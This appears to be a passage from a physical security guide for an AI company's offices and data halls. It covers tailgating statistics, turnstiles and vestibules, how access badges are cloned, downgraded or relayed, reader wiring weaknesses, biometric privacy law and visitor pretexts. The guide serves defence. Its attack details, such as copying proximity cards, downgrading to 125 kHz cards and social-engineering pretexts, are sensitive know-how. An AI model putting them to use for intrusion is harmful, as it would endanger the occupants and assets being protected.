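Training can make employees less likely to comply with strangers' requests, at least briefly. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, 31 testers visited 118 employees and used a script to ask for their office keys. Half of the employees, chosen at random, had received awareness material beforehand. CREST reports that 37 percent of people who had received such information gave up a key, compared with 59 percent of those who had not. The improvement disappeared when more time passed between the awareness campaign and the visit.

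In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues measured how quickly the effect can fade. They phoned 48 Twente employees and tried to persuade them to install software from an unknown website. Some had received a leaflet and a card holder with a printed warning either one or two weeks earlier.

| Group | Installed the software | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 12 of 26 | 46% |
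| Campaign one week earlier | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| Campaign two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 | 55% |

The experiment supports the view that a company shouldn't count on one leaflet a year, but it doesn't show that all security training wears off in a fortnight. The groups are so small that a single extra victim would have doubled the one-week rate. Bullée and colleagues also counted anyone who couldn't remember receiving the material as untrained, so the table compares people who remembered the campaign with everyone else. Resisting a caller is also a different task from closing a door on somebody.

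CREST recommends regular training in varied forms, because repeating the same message can be counterproductive. The airport tests suggest that repeated testing also helps. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran about 3,000 tests of its own at 79 airports in spring 1999, and its testers got into secure areas 56 percent of the time. They got in 40 percent of the time at ten airports the following winter, and 31 percent of the time at 83 airports in February and March 2000. These were different sets of airports, so the fall does not reliably measure improvement. The Inspector General nevertheless credited the testing and the corrections that followed, but warned that testing alone would not be enough.

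At one airport where employees kept letting people through the doors, managers posted guards there, and the Inspector General then judged that access was effectively controlled. Guards are expensive, though, because staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness.

A written rule can make refusal less personal, because if everyone has to badge in, an employee who asks a stranger to do so is not singling that person out. The Defense Department told its staff to use only their own badge or code, never to let anyone else in, to challenge people without proper badges and to report suspicious activity. Service Canada's *What's the big deal if…*, a guide for government staff, gives the reason for such rules, which is that the person holding the door can't know whether a follower is there legitimately.

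None of these studies isolates the effect of the one-badge rule, so its value is a matter of judgement. It probably works best when employees need little courage to follow it. Infosecurity Magazine suggests a line for them to use: "Let me contact reception and get someone to help you." There has to be someone at reception to call, and managers have to follow the rule themselves. If a senior executive walks past the badge readers because everyone knows their face, or a receptionist gets into trouble for delaying an important guest, other employees will conclude that management doesn't take the rule seriously.

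### Why high compliance is not enough

Suppose that each employee lets a follower in with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one employee keeps the follower out is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* employees in a row all do so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them lets the follower in is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 95 percent of employees keep followers out, *p* is 0.05. The chance that at least one of ten employees lets a follower in is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

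| Compliance | 1 employee | 10 employees | 50 employees | 100 employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 98% | 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

To keep an intruder who tries to follow each of 100 employees below a 5 percent chance of getting in, each employee could let in no more than about one follower in 1,950. No awareness campaign comes close to that rate. At the FAA's best rate of 31 percent, three attempts would give an intruder a 67 percent chance of getting in.

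Compliance varies between employees, which raises the risk. If ten employees each turn away followers 95 percent of the time, the chance that at least one lets a follower in is 40 percent. If nine always turn followers away and the tenth does so half the time, average compliance is still 95 percent, but the chance rises to 50 percent. A company can therefore gain more by finding the door or team where people often break the rule than by reminding everyone of it.

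In one respect the formula is too pessimistic, because it assumes that an intruder can go on trying unnoticed. Suppose instead that each attempt ends in entry with probability *p*, in a report to security with probability *c*, or in nothing more than a closed door, and that a report puts an end to the attempts. The chance that the intruder gets in before anyone reports them is then

*p* ÷ (*p* + *c*).

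If *p* and *c* are both 5 percent, the intruder succeeds half the time. If *c* rises to 45 percent, the chance falls to 10 percent, even though employees are just as likely to hold the door. Reporting a stranger is easier than confronting one, so it may be more realistic to ask of staff.

### Alarms and anti-passback

The door-held alarm, which sounds when a door stays open past a time limit, is the weakest technical measure. It costs little because most controlled doors already have the position switch it needs, and it takes up no space. It can detect a door that is wedged open or that an employee is holding for a long line of people, but not a stranger who walks in right behind an employee. A shorter limit would catch more held doors, but more people with boxes or walking sticks would also set off the alarm.

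Anti-passback gives employees a selfish reason to badge every time they enter or leave. Someone who badges in but follows a colleague out is still recorded as inside, so their badge will not open the door the next morning. Someone who follows a colleague in and badges out creates an exit without an entry, which the software can flag. As employees get used to badging every time, a person who never does begins to stand out.

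Anti-passback doesn't stop a stranger without a badge from following one employee in and another out. It also requires a second reader at each door and some administrative work. After a fire drill, for example, the system still records everybody as inside, and someone has to reset it before employees can return.

Cameras can fill part of this gap by showing two people when the log has only one badge read. ASIS International (2023), an association of security professionals, found that 54 percent of organisations had connected their access control to video monitoring. But the footage only helps to reconstruct an intrusion afterwards unless a person or an automated system is monitoring it live.

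### Turnstiles and vestibules

Optical turnstiles detect whether more than one person enters on a single badge read. They consist of a row of waist-high cabinets with light beams across each lane, usually with glass panels that open after a valid read. If a second person interrupts the beams, the turnstile sounds an alarm and may close the panels. The sensors can mistake two people very close together for one, or a wheeled suitcase for a second person. A determined intruder can also climb over the panels or push through them, so a guard has to be near enough to respond. But the lanes are quick to pass through and fit into most large lobbies.

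Full-height turnstiles are revolving cages of metal bars that turn just far enough for one person after each valid read. Nobody can climb over them, so they can work without a guard at a perimeter fence or an unattended entrance, but few companies would want one in the lobby where they greet job candidates. The turnstiles are slower than optical lanes, awkward with luggage and impassable for a wheelchair or a trolley. Two people who cooperate may still be able to squeeze into one compartment.

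The strongest option is an access control vestibule, a small space between two interlocked doors. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) would require vestibules at every entrance to the most protected zones. They quote NIST's explanation that interlocked doors can limit how many people enter and hold them inside while the system or a guard verifies their authorisation. Someone who enters on a valid badge must let the outer door close before the inner one will open, so a tailgater never has an open path through both doors.

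Interlocking doors alone don't prevent tailgating, since two people could stand in the vestibule together. An occupancy sensor, such as an overhead depth camera or a weighing floor, has to check that only one person is inside. A fingerprint or face check in the vestibule can then confirm that the badge belongs to that person. The draft SL5 standard combines interlocking doors, more than one proof of identity and anti-tailgating sensors.

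Vestibules fail mostly because of their sensors. If the settings are too strict, the system will reject people with large rucksacks, and if they are too lenient, it may accept two people as one. The interlock also depends on the procedure for overriding it, because people can walk straight through if a guard opens both doors to clear a queue.

Each vestibule takes up as much floor space as a small room and needs strong walls. Aurigemma and Mattson note that vestibules can be prohibitively expensive and are sometimes impossible to fit into a leased building. This is one reason employers put so much responsibility on their staff. TechTarget's *What is tailgating (piggybacking) and how to prevent it?* calls education the most effective way to prevent tailgating. That claim is hard to reconcile with a 37 percent failure rate after training, although education is the easiest measure to introduce.

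### Lanes for a morning peak

The time each person needs to pass determines how many lanes a building must have. To find the number, multiply the number of arrivals by the seconds per person and divide by the time for which each lane is usable:

lanes = arrivals × seconds per person ÷ (length of the peak in seconds × usable share).

An example office has 1,500 employees, 900 of whom arrive in the busiest half hour. If misread badges, dropped bags and gaps between people take up a fifth of that time, each lane has 1,440 usable seconds. These figures and the passage times in this table are assumptions, and a company should replace the passage times with timings from its own doors.

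| Entrance | Seconds per person | Total seconds needed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical turnstile | 3 | 2,700 | 2 |
| Full-height turnstile | 5 | 4,500 | 4 |
| Vestibule | 15 | 13,500 | 10 |

Few office lobbies have room for ten vestibules. With only four, 384 people would get in during the half hour and 516 would still be outside, and the last of them would wait about another 40 minutes. Even with enough vestibules, if all 1,500 employees enter twice a day, 12 more seconds per entry adds up to ten working hours a day across the company.

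People don't arrive evenly, either. If 100 of them come off the same train, the last will wait two and a half minutes at two optical lanes. If the queue gets too long, someone will be tempted to open a side gate and let everybody through, just when a stranger is hardest to notice. The company also needs a spare lane in case one breaks down.

A data hall has far fewer users. If 30 technicians arrive for a shift, a single vestibule that takes 15 seconds per person admits them all in seven and a half minutes. Optical turnstiles therefore suit the lobby, where speed matters most, and vestibules suit areas further in, where there is more to protect and less traffic. An AI company can do the same in its offices by putting a vestibule in front of a restricted research room, so most employees never have to queue for it.

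### Exits, wheelchairs, deliveries and false alarms

A door that admits only one person at a time must still let everyone out in an emergency. Turnstile panels must open and vestibule doors must release during a fire alarm, and the building also needs ordinary exit doors. These exits are locked from the outside but open from the inside, so a stranger can slip in as an employee leaves, or an employee can let someone in. An alarm that sounds whenever someone opens a fire exit discourages both, if staff respond to it.

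After an evacuation, hundreds of people want to return at once, many of whom left their badges on their desks. Guards need a plan for this, because waving everyone in would admit any stranger who had joined the crowd.

Wheelchair users need a wider lane and more time, and both make it easier for a second person to follow. The sensors also have to distinguish an intruder from a companion pushing the chair. Many lobbies use a side gate that a receptionist opens. If the gate has no reader or sensor of its own, it becomes the easiest way past the turnstiles, because anyone who has a pram or parcel, or gives a plausible excuse, can ask to use it. A wide lane with the same checks as the others is safer, and wheelchair users don't have to ask for help to get through.

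Server racks and pallets don't fit through a turnstile or an ordinary vestibule. They need a large door, which stays open far longer than a person takes to walk through, with several people around it. A data centre can make the loading bay work like a vestibule, with an inner door that stays locked until the outer one has shut. Sensors are of little use while a crew is moving equipment through, so someone has to watch the door and count the people who enter.

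False alarms are a problem for every measure that depends on a human response. Suppose a site has 2,000 door openings a day, and 1 percent of them last long enough to set off an alarm for innocent reasons. The guards then get 20 false alarms a day, or 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. If one intruder a year also sets off an alarm, only about one alarm in 5,000 is real. Telling the guards to take every alarm seriously is unlikely to work for long, so it is better to remove the causes of false alarms, for example by repairing slow door closers, giving delivery crews their own entrance or adjusting a sensor that is triggered by rucksacks, until there are few enough alarms for someone to check each one.

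## Badges: how they prove identity and how they are copied

Turnstiles and vestibules admit one person for each valid credential, so an intruder with a working copy of a badge can get through. How hard a badge is to copy depends on what the card and reader send each other by radio. The oldest cards send a fixed number to any reader. Later cards protect the number with a secret, but the secret is weak or too many cards depend on it. Modern cards each use their own strong key to answer a different challenge from the reader at every entry.

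### A fixed number

The oldest contactless cards, known as proximity cards, work at a radio frequency of 125 kHz. They have no battery and draw power from the reader's field. When a card comes within range of any reader, including a stranger's, it sends a single message containing its number, which never changes. Anyone who has read the number once can write it to a blank card and replay it at the door. Haskins and Stevado (2023), in *Unlocking doors from half a continent away*, found a copying device on sale for $41.50 and considered these cards clearly inappropriate for protecting sensitive assets.

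*Understanding Card Data Formats*, a white paper from HID, one of the largest makers of badges and readers, describes a common public 26-bit format.

| Part | Bits | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Site code, usually the same for all of a company's cards | 8 | 256 (0 to 255) |
| Card number | 16 | 65,536 (0 to 65,535) |
| Parity, a check for transmission errors | 2 | none of its own, because the other 24 bits determine it |

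The number of different cards is therefore

2⁸ × 2¹⁶ = 2²⁴ = 16,777,216.

None of these values is secret. If an engineer's badge has site code 20 and card number 1,000, colleagues' badges probably have the same site code and card numbers near 1,000, because suppliers tend to sell cards in numbered batches. The parity bits help the controller detect errors in transmission from the reader, but they don't stop a forger, who can calculate them.

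If a company has issued 1,500 such cards, a random guess among all 16.7 million values would match a valid card about once in 11,000 attempts. Someone who knows the site code would match one about once in 44. An alarm after a few refused reads in a row makes guessing much riskier, but it does not stop a copied card, which works the first time.

HID doesn't restrict duplicates in the 26-bit format, so two companies may own cards with identical numbers, and a visitor's badge from another employer could open a door by accident. HID manages more than 1,000 other formats, many of which make card numbers harder to guess, but a longer number is just as easy to copy if the card transmits it to any card reader.

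### Secrets that did not hold

MIFARE Classic, a card from the Dutch chip maker NXP, releases its protected data only to a reader that holds the same key. The card and the reader check this by exchanging random numbers and encrypted replies. The random numbers change each time, so a recording of one entry does not work at the next. The encryption, however, was weak. The key has only 48 bits, and NXP kept the cipher, CRYPTO1, secret, so outside cryptographers could not test it before the cards were in use.

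Researchers reconstructed Crypto-1, the cipher used in MIFARE Classic cards. Courtois, Nohl and O'Neil (2008) then reported in *Algebraic Attacks on the Crypto-1 Stream Cipher in MiFare Classic* that they could recover a full key in 200 seconds on a PC, and they rated the cipher's security as "close to zero". Radboud University's Digital Security group announced a successful attack in *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008), having demonstrated it on the group's own access control system. According to NXP figures quoted by Garcia et al. (2008), about 200 million of these cards were in use and made up some 85 percent of the contactless smart card market.

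Manufacturers responded with hardened versions. Meijer and Verdult broke those too in *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (2015), and noted that MIFARE Classic was still the most widely deployed contactless smart card in the world. In 2020, the Chinese manufacturer Fudan released a compatible chip meant to resist every known attack that needs only the card. Quarkslab's *MIFARE Classic static encrypted nonce and backdoors* (2024) revealed that this chip has a hardware backdoor, a hidden key that is the same in every copy. Anyone who knows it can recover all the other keys on a card within minutes, even if those keys differ from card to card. Quarkslab found Fudan's chips in hotels across the US, Europe and India, and many buyers probably don't know they have them.

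An intruder may not need cryptanalysis to copy a badge. *Reverse Engineering and Security Evaluation of Commercial Tags for RFID-Based IoT Applications* (2024) found that a university's MIFARE Classic card still used its factory default keys.

HID's early iCLASS cards had a different weakness. HID introduced them in 2002 as a secure replacement for its proximity cards and gave each card its own key, which the reader calculates from a master key and the card's serial number. This technique, called key diversification, should limit the damage from a stolen card key to one card, but anyone with the master key can calculate every card's key. Garcia, de Koning Gans and Verdult (2014), in *Wirelessly Lockpicking a Smart Card Reader*, found that all iCLASS Standard cards worldwide depended on the same master key, which every reader contained. They could recover a card's key within a day and use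 it to work out the master key.

Customers could pay more for iCLASS Elite, which gave each system its own master key but was easier to break. Garcia and colleagues exploited a flaw in its extra diversification step and recovered a system's master key in five seconds on an ordinary laptop, after 15 authentication attempts with a legitimate reader. HID had sold more than 300 million iCLASS cards by then, and its users included Mexico City's airport and the US naval base at Pearl Harbor.

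### Challenge and response

NXP's MIFARE DESFire and HID's Seos use published ciphers, mainly the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which cryptographers have tested for decades. In a well-configured system, the reader first obtains the card's serial number and uses it with the site's master key to derive that card's key. The card then sends a random number, called a challenge. The reader returns a response that only a holder of the key could calculate, along with its own challenge, which the card answers in turn. The card's key is never transmitted during this exchange. Both sides then derive a temporary key to encrypt the rest of the communication, including the number that identifies the employee.

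*MIFARE DESFire in Practice*, a 2026 review by Přeučil, Oswald and Novotný, reports that DESFire cards from version EV1 onward currently cannot be cloned if they use encryption. Haskins and Stevado likewise knew of no weakness that would allow a Seos card to be cloned.

An attacker who obtains the keys can still make valid cards. Přeučil and colleagues describe several systems that used sound cards but handled the keys badly:

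- In 2013, a researcher recovered a master key from the memory of a reader's chip.
- In 2021, a security company found that Telenot's management software derived its keys from the time of day using a predictable function. The company's researchers had a working fake card in about three minutes.
- In 2023, another researcher found a master key written into the software of a New Zealand manufacturer's readers, which also chose their "random" numbers from only about 8,000 starting values.
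- In 2024, Přeučil and colleagues themselves examined a Czech system that used the same key for every card.

The remedy in each case is better key management. Přeučil and colleagues recommend a strong master key for each site and different keys for every card. They also recommend storing the master key in the controller, ideally in a tamper-resistant chip, rather than in the reader, which is on the public side of the door.

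HID's iCLASS SE platform, introduced in 2011, had a similar problem. DEF CON's *High Intensity Deconstruction* (2024), a conference talk announcement, says that most government agencies and Fortune 500 companies use the platform. Technicians set up its readers with special configuration cards. CISA's *HID Global Reader Configuration Cards* (2024), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, warned that someone close to one of these cards could extract the keys and use them to create credentials. CISA knew of no such attack. HID advised customers to destroy configuration cards they no longer needed and to lock their readers' settings. It also offered customers who shared its standard key a free upgrade to a key of their own, though they would have to update both their readers and their cards.

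### How long a repair takes

Hotel locks are the best evidence of how slowly a flaw disappears after its discovery. In September 2022, researchers told the lock maker dormakaba about weaknesses in its Saflok system. With one keycard from a hotel, even an expired one, they could forge a pair of cards that opened every room there. One reason, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-29916* (2024), was that the system calculated card keys only from the card's serial number, which is not secret. Wouters, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Unsaflok*, report that the weaknesses affected more than 3 million doors at over 13,000 properties in 131 countries.

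The first hotels received an upgrade in November 2023, 14 months after the report. By March 2024, when the researchers went public, dormakaba had updated or replaced about 36 percent of the locks, leaving more than 1.9 million doors exposed. Each hotel had to update or replace every lock, reissue every keycard, and upgrade its front-desk software and the devices that write the cards. Lifts, car parks and payment systems sometimes needed changes too.

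Neither Wouters and colleagues nor dormakaba's *Saflok systems (System 6000™, Ambiance™, and Community™)* reports any real-world use of the flaw. This is only mildly reassuring, because the lock's log could record an entry made with a forged card under the wrong card or staff member, and a hotel might then suspect its own cleaner.

RAND lists what appears to be the same research among its examples of attacks on access control, along with an earlier flaw in Onity hotel locks. Fixing an Onity lock required a new circuit board, and for months the company refused to pay for replacements. In 2024, RAND thought many of these locks might still be vulnerable.

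Some upgraded Saflok hotels moved from MIFARE Classic to another NXP card, the Ultralight C. *BREAKMEIFYOUCAN!* (Nye, Teuwen and colleagues, January 2026) showed that this card had weaknesses too. In certain real deployments, an attacker could cut the number of possible keys from 2¹¹² to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) or less, few enough for a modest computer to try them all. The newer Ultralight AES can be similarly affected, particularly if the system doesn't check messages for tampering.

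Two other lock makers replied that the problem depends on configuration. Salto (2025) said its products had always included several of the safeguards that NXP recommends, and Vingcard's *Academic Research Publication Referencing MIFARE Ultralight AES* (2026) describes the attack as targeting cards that lack the recommended settings. Nye and colleagues largely agree, since they call for proper configuration and separate keys for each card. But hotel managers and office landlords can't see these settings by looking at a card, so they have to ask the supplier for evidence of them.

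An AI company has far fewer doors than a hotel chain and can require employees to come in for new badges, but it may share a building with other tenants whose badges work on the same lobby readers and lifts. Before buying a system, the company should therefore find out how it would change every key, who would have to agree and how long the change would take.

### The wire behind the reader

Even a secure card protects its number only as far as the reader. The reader then sends the number along a cable to the controller, and for decades most readers did this using a standard called Wiegand, which has no encryption. Someone with access to the cable can record employees' badge numbers and replay them to the controller, even if the old cards have been replaced with DESFire or Seos.

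The replacement is the Open Supervised Device Protocol (OSDP), which became an international standard in 2020. OSDP monitors the wiring and supports AES encryption in a mode called the secure channel, according to IT Brew's *The new standard for door access control might not be all it's* (2023). *Badge of Shame*, by Bishop Fox, a security firm that clients hire to test their defences, identifies five weaknesses in how manufacturers and installers use OSDP.

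| Weakness | What the owner can do |
|---|---|
| Encryption is optional, and some equipment sold as supporting OSDP lacks it | Buy equipment certified as "OSDP Verified" and check that encryption is on |
| A device on the cable can make a reader appear unable to encrypt | Set the controller to refuse unencrypted readers |
| A set-up mode that hands out the encryption key may stay on after installation | Turn it off as soon as the reader works |
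| Some products use keys copied from sample programs | Buy certified equipment and generate new keys |
| A replacement reader may receive its key over a cable that someone is already monitoring | Load the key over a short cable at the controller, then mount the reader at the door |

An owner can deal with most of these by choosing suitable equipment and settings. The last is harder, because an intruder may deliberately break a reader and wait for a technician to replace it. Bishop Fox advises owners to treat every tamper alarm, and every reader that suddenly stops working, as a possible attack. This is practical only if readers rarely fail for other reasons.

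The Security Industry Association, the trade body behind OSDP, thanked Bishop Fox in *Black Hat 2023 Session Underscores Importance of Implementing OSDP Properly* (2023) and said the firm's recommendations would go into the next version, 2.3. But a new version of the standard won't change the settings on controllers already in use. Even with its flaws, OSDP with the secure channel is much better than Wiegand, which has no protection against an intruder who can reach the cable.

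### Old cards on new readers

A company with thousands of badges can't replace them all overnight, so it usually installs readers that accept both old and new cards. As long as the readers accept the old cards, a copy of one will still open the door.

Even an employee who already has a modern card can be impersonated if the new readers still accept old-style cards. An intruder with equipment that can legitimately read the modern card can get its number without breaking the encryption, then write that number to an old-style card. The new reader accepts the old-style card and passes the same number to the controller.

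*HID Standard Profile Makes 13.56 MHz SE / Seos As Vulnerable* (2023), from IPVM, a trade publication that tests security equipment, reported that most HID readers were open to this downgrade because the "standard profile" on HID's order form left 125 kHz cards enabled. IPVM considered the downgrade a far more serious practical risk than the OSDP weaknesses. HID told IPVM that it knew of no security incidents involving the method and recommended that sites disable card types they no longer use.

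Several installers and consultants objected in the comments that this was old news. About six years earlier, one installer had used the method to persuade a customer to replace its readers, entering the building with a copy of the security director's badge. The installer had also seen a box of cards behind the reception desk labelled with the format, site code and number range, which would have been enough to make a badge without touching anyone's card. Others blamed installers who order the most versatile reader because it works everywhere. The objection makes the problem more worrying, because it means specialists had known about it for years while customers kept buying readers with that setting.

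Old cards remain common. Campus ID News reports a survey in which one in three companies still supported 125 kHz cards, 19 percent MIFARE Classic and 15 percent iCLASS, compared with 18 percent for the newer Seos and 16 percent for DESFire. This appears to be the survey of more than 1,200 security professionals described in Security Buyer's *New State of Physical Access Control Report from HID* (2024). HID, a partner in that survey, sells the replacements, and the respondents may not be typical. The figures add up to more than 100 percent once phones and other credentials are included, so many companies must accept several kinds at once.

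The fix is to set an end date for the migration and then switch off the old card types on every reader. Someone should then test each door with an old card. The company also needs to protect the readers' settings with its own key, or a configuration card or app may be able to turn the old types back on.

### Lending, theft, relays and tampering

If a log shows that an absent employee's badge opened a door, someone may have cloned the badge, but the employee may also have lent or lost it, or an intruder may have attacked another part of the system. Better cards prevent only some of these problems.

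| Problem | What happens | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | The intruder uses a second credential with the same data | Modern cards with separate, well-kept keys |
| Lending | The owner gives the real badge to someone else | A biometric check, and consequences for lending |
| Theft | The intruder uses the real badge before the company cancels it | Quick reporting and cancellation, plus a PIN |
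| Relay attack | The intruder forwards messages between the door and a real badge elsewhere | A strict time limit on replies, plus a PIN |
| Software tampering | The intruder adds or changes a credential in the system's records | Few administrator accounts, and a second person to review changes |

The owner of a cloned badge still has a working badge, so they have no reason to report anything. Anti-passback can expose the clone if one badge is used to enter while the other is recorded as inside. Once security staff suspect a clone, they should cancel the badge number and issue a new one, because a replacement card with the same number would leave the clone working.

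Lending a badge gets around the security of any card because the badge is genuine. Requiring a PIN helps little, since the owner can share that too. Lending can also hide an absence, as when a colleague scanned a Google engineer's badge to make the engineer appear to be at work.

**Theft** gives an intruder a working badge until the company cancels it. Employees report a missing badge sooner if they need it every day and don't expect a reprimand. Companies may be overconfident about how quickly they can cancel access. In a survey of 500 IT and cybersecurity decision makers by the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group, and HID, 94 percent said they could revoke a departing employee's access within 24 hours, yet 35 percent had experienced delays or failures in the past two years. The question was about departing employees, but cancelling a lost badge depends on much of the same process.

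**Relay attacks** work even against a card that can't be cloned. One person holds a device near an employee's badge, perhaps on a train, while an accomplice holds another at the door. The devices pass messages between the badge and the door's reader, which complete a valid exchange. Haskins and Stevado opened a Seos door in their laboratory using a card about 1,960 kilometres away and equipment that cost around $880.

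Such an attack takes longer than a normal entry. A radio signal travels the few centimetres between card and reader and back in less than a billionth of a second, whereas the internet connection in the long-distance test added about 99 thousandths of a second to each exchange. The readers had a time limit, but the standard lets a card request more time, and Haskins and Stevado used this unauthenticated request to extend the limit. They propose that readers reject slow replies, a change manufacturers could make through an update.

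DESFire EV2 and later cards have a proximity check that measures response times, but it isn't foolproof. Přeučil and colleagues cite a researcher who made a card respond about 20 percent faster than normal and calculated that this would allow a relay over at least 40 kilometres. They still recommend the check, with a separate key for each card. A relay also requires both accomplices to act at the same moment, and it gives them one entry without a copy of the card to use later.

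**Software tampering** targets the access control server rather than the badge. An intruder who controls the server can enrol a new card, extend an old card's permissions or erase events from the log. Security equipment can itself be hacked. RAND cites a group that gained access to hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras and, in some cases, to the internal networks of the companies using them. CISA advises owners to keep control systems off the public internet and separate from business networks. Regularly comparing active badges with the staff list would reveal any badge that belongs to nobody.

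### Phones, PINs and the federal card

A **phone credential** stores the key in the phone, ideally in a protected chip, and presents it to the reader by short-range radio. People notice a missing phone quickly and rarely lend one, and the company can cancel the credential remotely. If the phone has to be unlocked first, a thief needs the owner's face, finger or passcode, and an attacker can't relay the signal from a locked phone in someone's pocket. Many phones can open doors without being unlocked, which is faster but removes both protections.

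The enrolment process needs as much protection as the phone. If employees can add a phone by logging in to their work account, an intruder who takes over an account can enrol their own phone. *HID's 2026 security report shows changing approach to identity management* (Security Systems News, 2026) lists phone credentials reaching "critical mass" among the report's trends. Wide adoption doesn't show that they are safer. Adding phone credentials also leaves old Wiegand cables, and readers that still accept 125 kHz cards, as vulnerable as before.

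A **PIN** makes a found or copied badge much less useful. There are 10,000 four-digit PINs, so three random guesses before a lockout have a 0.03 percent chance of success. The real risk is higher because people choose birthdays and simple patterns, and a hidden camera can record the digits. Each employee needs a separate PIN, because a shared code soon becomes widely known and doesn't identify who used it.

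The **US federal identity card**, PIV (Personal Identity Verification), avoids a weakness of even good DESFire systems, which must keep a master key on site that an attacker could use to make valid cards. A PIV card has a private key that stays on its chip, and the reader checks the card's response using the matching public key in a digital certificate. The public key can't produce a valid response, so an intruder who dismantles the reader finds nothing that could be used to forge a card. The system can also check whether the issuing agency has revoked the card.

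These benefits depend on using the card properly. NIST SP 800-116, a guideline on using PIV cards at doors, calls for the card to answer a cryptographic challenge in every zone described earlier, with a PIN and then a biometric added in the more sensitive ones. NIST's 2022 revision of the PIV standard no longer allows the card's freely readable identifying number to be used for authentication.

A private company can't issue federal PIV cards, but it can buy cards and readers built on the same principle. They cost more, and entering a PIN at every door slows people down. The consultant Babak Javadi wrote in 2023, in the comments on IPVM's article, that a knowledgeable installer could build a great system with HID's newer readers, but he didn't recommend any of HID's non-PIV products for sites that must resist advanced attackers. This is one expert's view, but it fits the published failures,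 many of which involve a shared secret kept in the wrong place. For an AI company, the extra cost is easiest to justify at the data hall, where few people enter and those who do could physically reach the hardware holding the model weights.

### Biometrics and the number of people enrolled

A biometric reader compares a face, fingerprint or iris with a stored template, a set of measurements taken when the person enrolled. It is the only common check that makes a borrowed badge difficult to use. No two scans are identical, so the system accepts any scan that is similar enough to the template. Requiring a closer match keeps out more strangers but also rejects more employees.

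Let *f* be the false match rate, the chance that a stranger's scan matches one particular template. If people walk up without a badge, the system has to search all *N* templates. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match grows in the same way as a tailgater's chance of finding one employee who holds the door:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

| False match rate | 1 person enrolled | 100 people | 1,000 people | 5,000 people |
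|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

A reader that seems accurate in a small pilot can be unsafe for a whole company. If its false match rate is 1 in 10,000 per comparison, a stranger checked against 1,000 employees has about a 10 percent chance of getting in, and the log will record the entry under the matched employee's name.

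One-to-one matching avoids this growth. The employee presents a badge, and the system compares the scan only with the template for that badge. The chance of a false match stays at *f* however many people the company enrols, and a stranger also needs a working badge. But *f* assumes a random stranger. An intruder who steals the badge of a sibling or lookalike may have a much higher chance of matching, and *f* does not apply to one who uses a photograph or an artificial fingerprint. The scanner needs a way to detect such fakes, and a guard nearby makes them harder to use.

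False rejections limit how strict the threshold can be. If 1,500 employees each enter twice a day and the system wrongly rejects 1 percent of scans, 30 people a day need another way in. This alternative route must be as secure as the main check, since an intruder can falsely claim that the scanner failed.

A company can replace a stolen card number, but it can't replace biometrics such as an employee's fingerprints if the data leaks. Storing each employee's template only on their own badge avoids creating a central collection that could be stolen. One-to-one matching makes this possible because the system needs only that employee's template.

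### Biometric privacy law

The law may limit a company's choice of biometrics more than the technology does. The best-known US statute is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a private company collects a person's fingerprint or face scan, it must tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also have a public policy for deleting the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

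In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that every scan could count as a separate violation. An employer with 1,500 employees who each scanned in twice a day for 250 days could then have owed $750 million for a year of negligent violations. The state amended the law in 2024 to allow one recovery per person for repeated collection by the same method, which would cut the total to $1.5 million.

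Other states have different rules, so a single consent form may not work for a company with offices in one state and data centres in another. Texas requires notice and consent but leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $25,000 per violation. California's privacy law gives employees of larger businesses rights over their biometric data, including notice when the business collects it, but doesn't generally require written consent.

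European law is stricter about whether a company may use biometrics at all. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats biometric data used to identify people as a special category and prohibits its use unless an exception applies. Consent is a doubtful exception at work, because employees may not feel free to refuse. In February 2024, the British regulator, which applies a similar law, ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. Serco had not shown why less intrusive means, such as ID cards, would not have worked.

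An AI company has a stronger argument for checking fingerprints at a data hall than Serco had for using them to record working hours, but the argument is weaker at the front door of an ordinary office. Using biometrics only for the few rooms that need them keeps the number of people affected small. Where the law requires that employees have a real choice, those who decline will need another secure way in, such as a badge and PIN plus a guard who compares their face with the photograph on file.

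## Visitors, contractors and deliveries: checking who someone is

A badge reader compares a credential with a stored record, but most visitors have no record. A receptionist or guard has to decide who a visitor is and whether to let them in, often within a minute or two while other people wait. Staff may have only the visitor's own story, an identity document they haven't been trained to check and a host who isn't answering the phone.

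The receptionist also has more reason to fear turning away a genuine engineer than admitting an intruder. They will hear about the engineer the same day, from the engineer, the host and perhaps a manager, but they may never find out that they admitted an intruder. Without a firm rule, and managers who support the people applying it, the easy decision is to let the visitor in.

Staff at the desk need to know who the visitor is, whether the organisation they name sent them, and whether anyone in the building wants them there that day. A driving licence helps only with the first question, and even a genuine one is no evidence that its owner repairs cooling units.

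### Pretexts and the assumptions behind them

An intruder with a good pretext has a convincing answer on one of these points and relies on staff to assume the rest.

| Pretext | What staff tend to assume | Check that doesn't rely on the visitor |
|---|---|---|
| The expected technician | Something always needs repair, so somebody must have called | The facilities team looks for a work order |
| The late interviewee | A nervous person in a hurry needs help, and the recruiter forgot to tell reception | The recruiter comes to the lobby |
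| The cleaner | Someone in uniform who works in the evening belongs there | The guard consults the cleaning company's list for that shift |
| The inspector | An official has a right to enter, and delay could cause trouble | The desk calls the authority on its published number |
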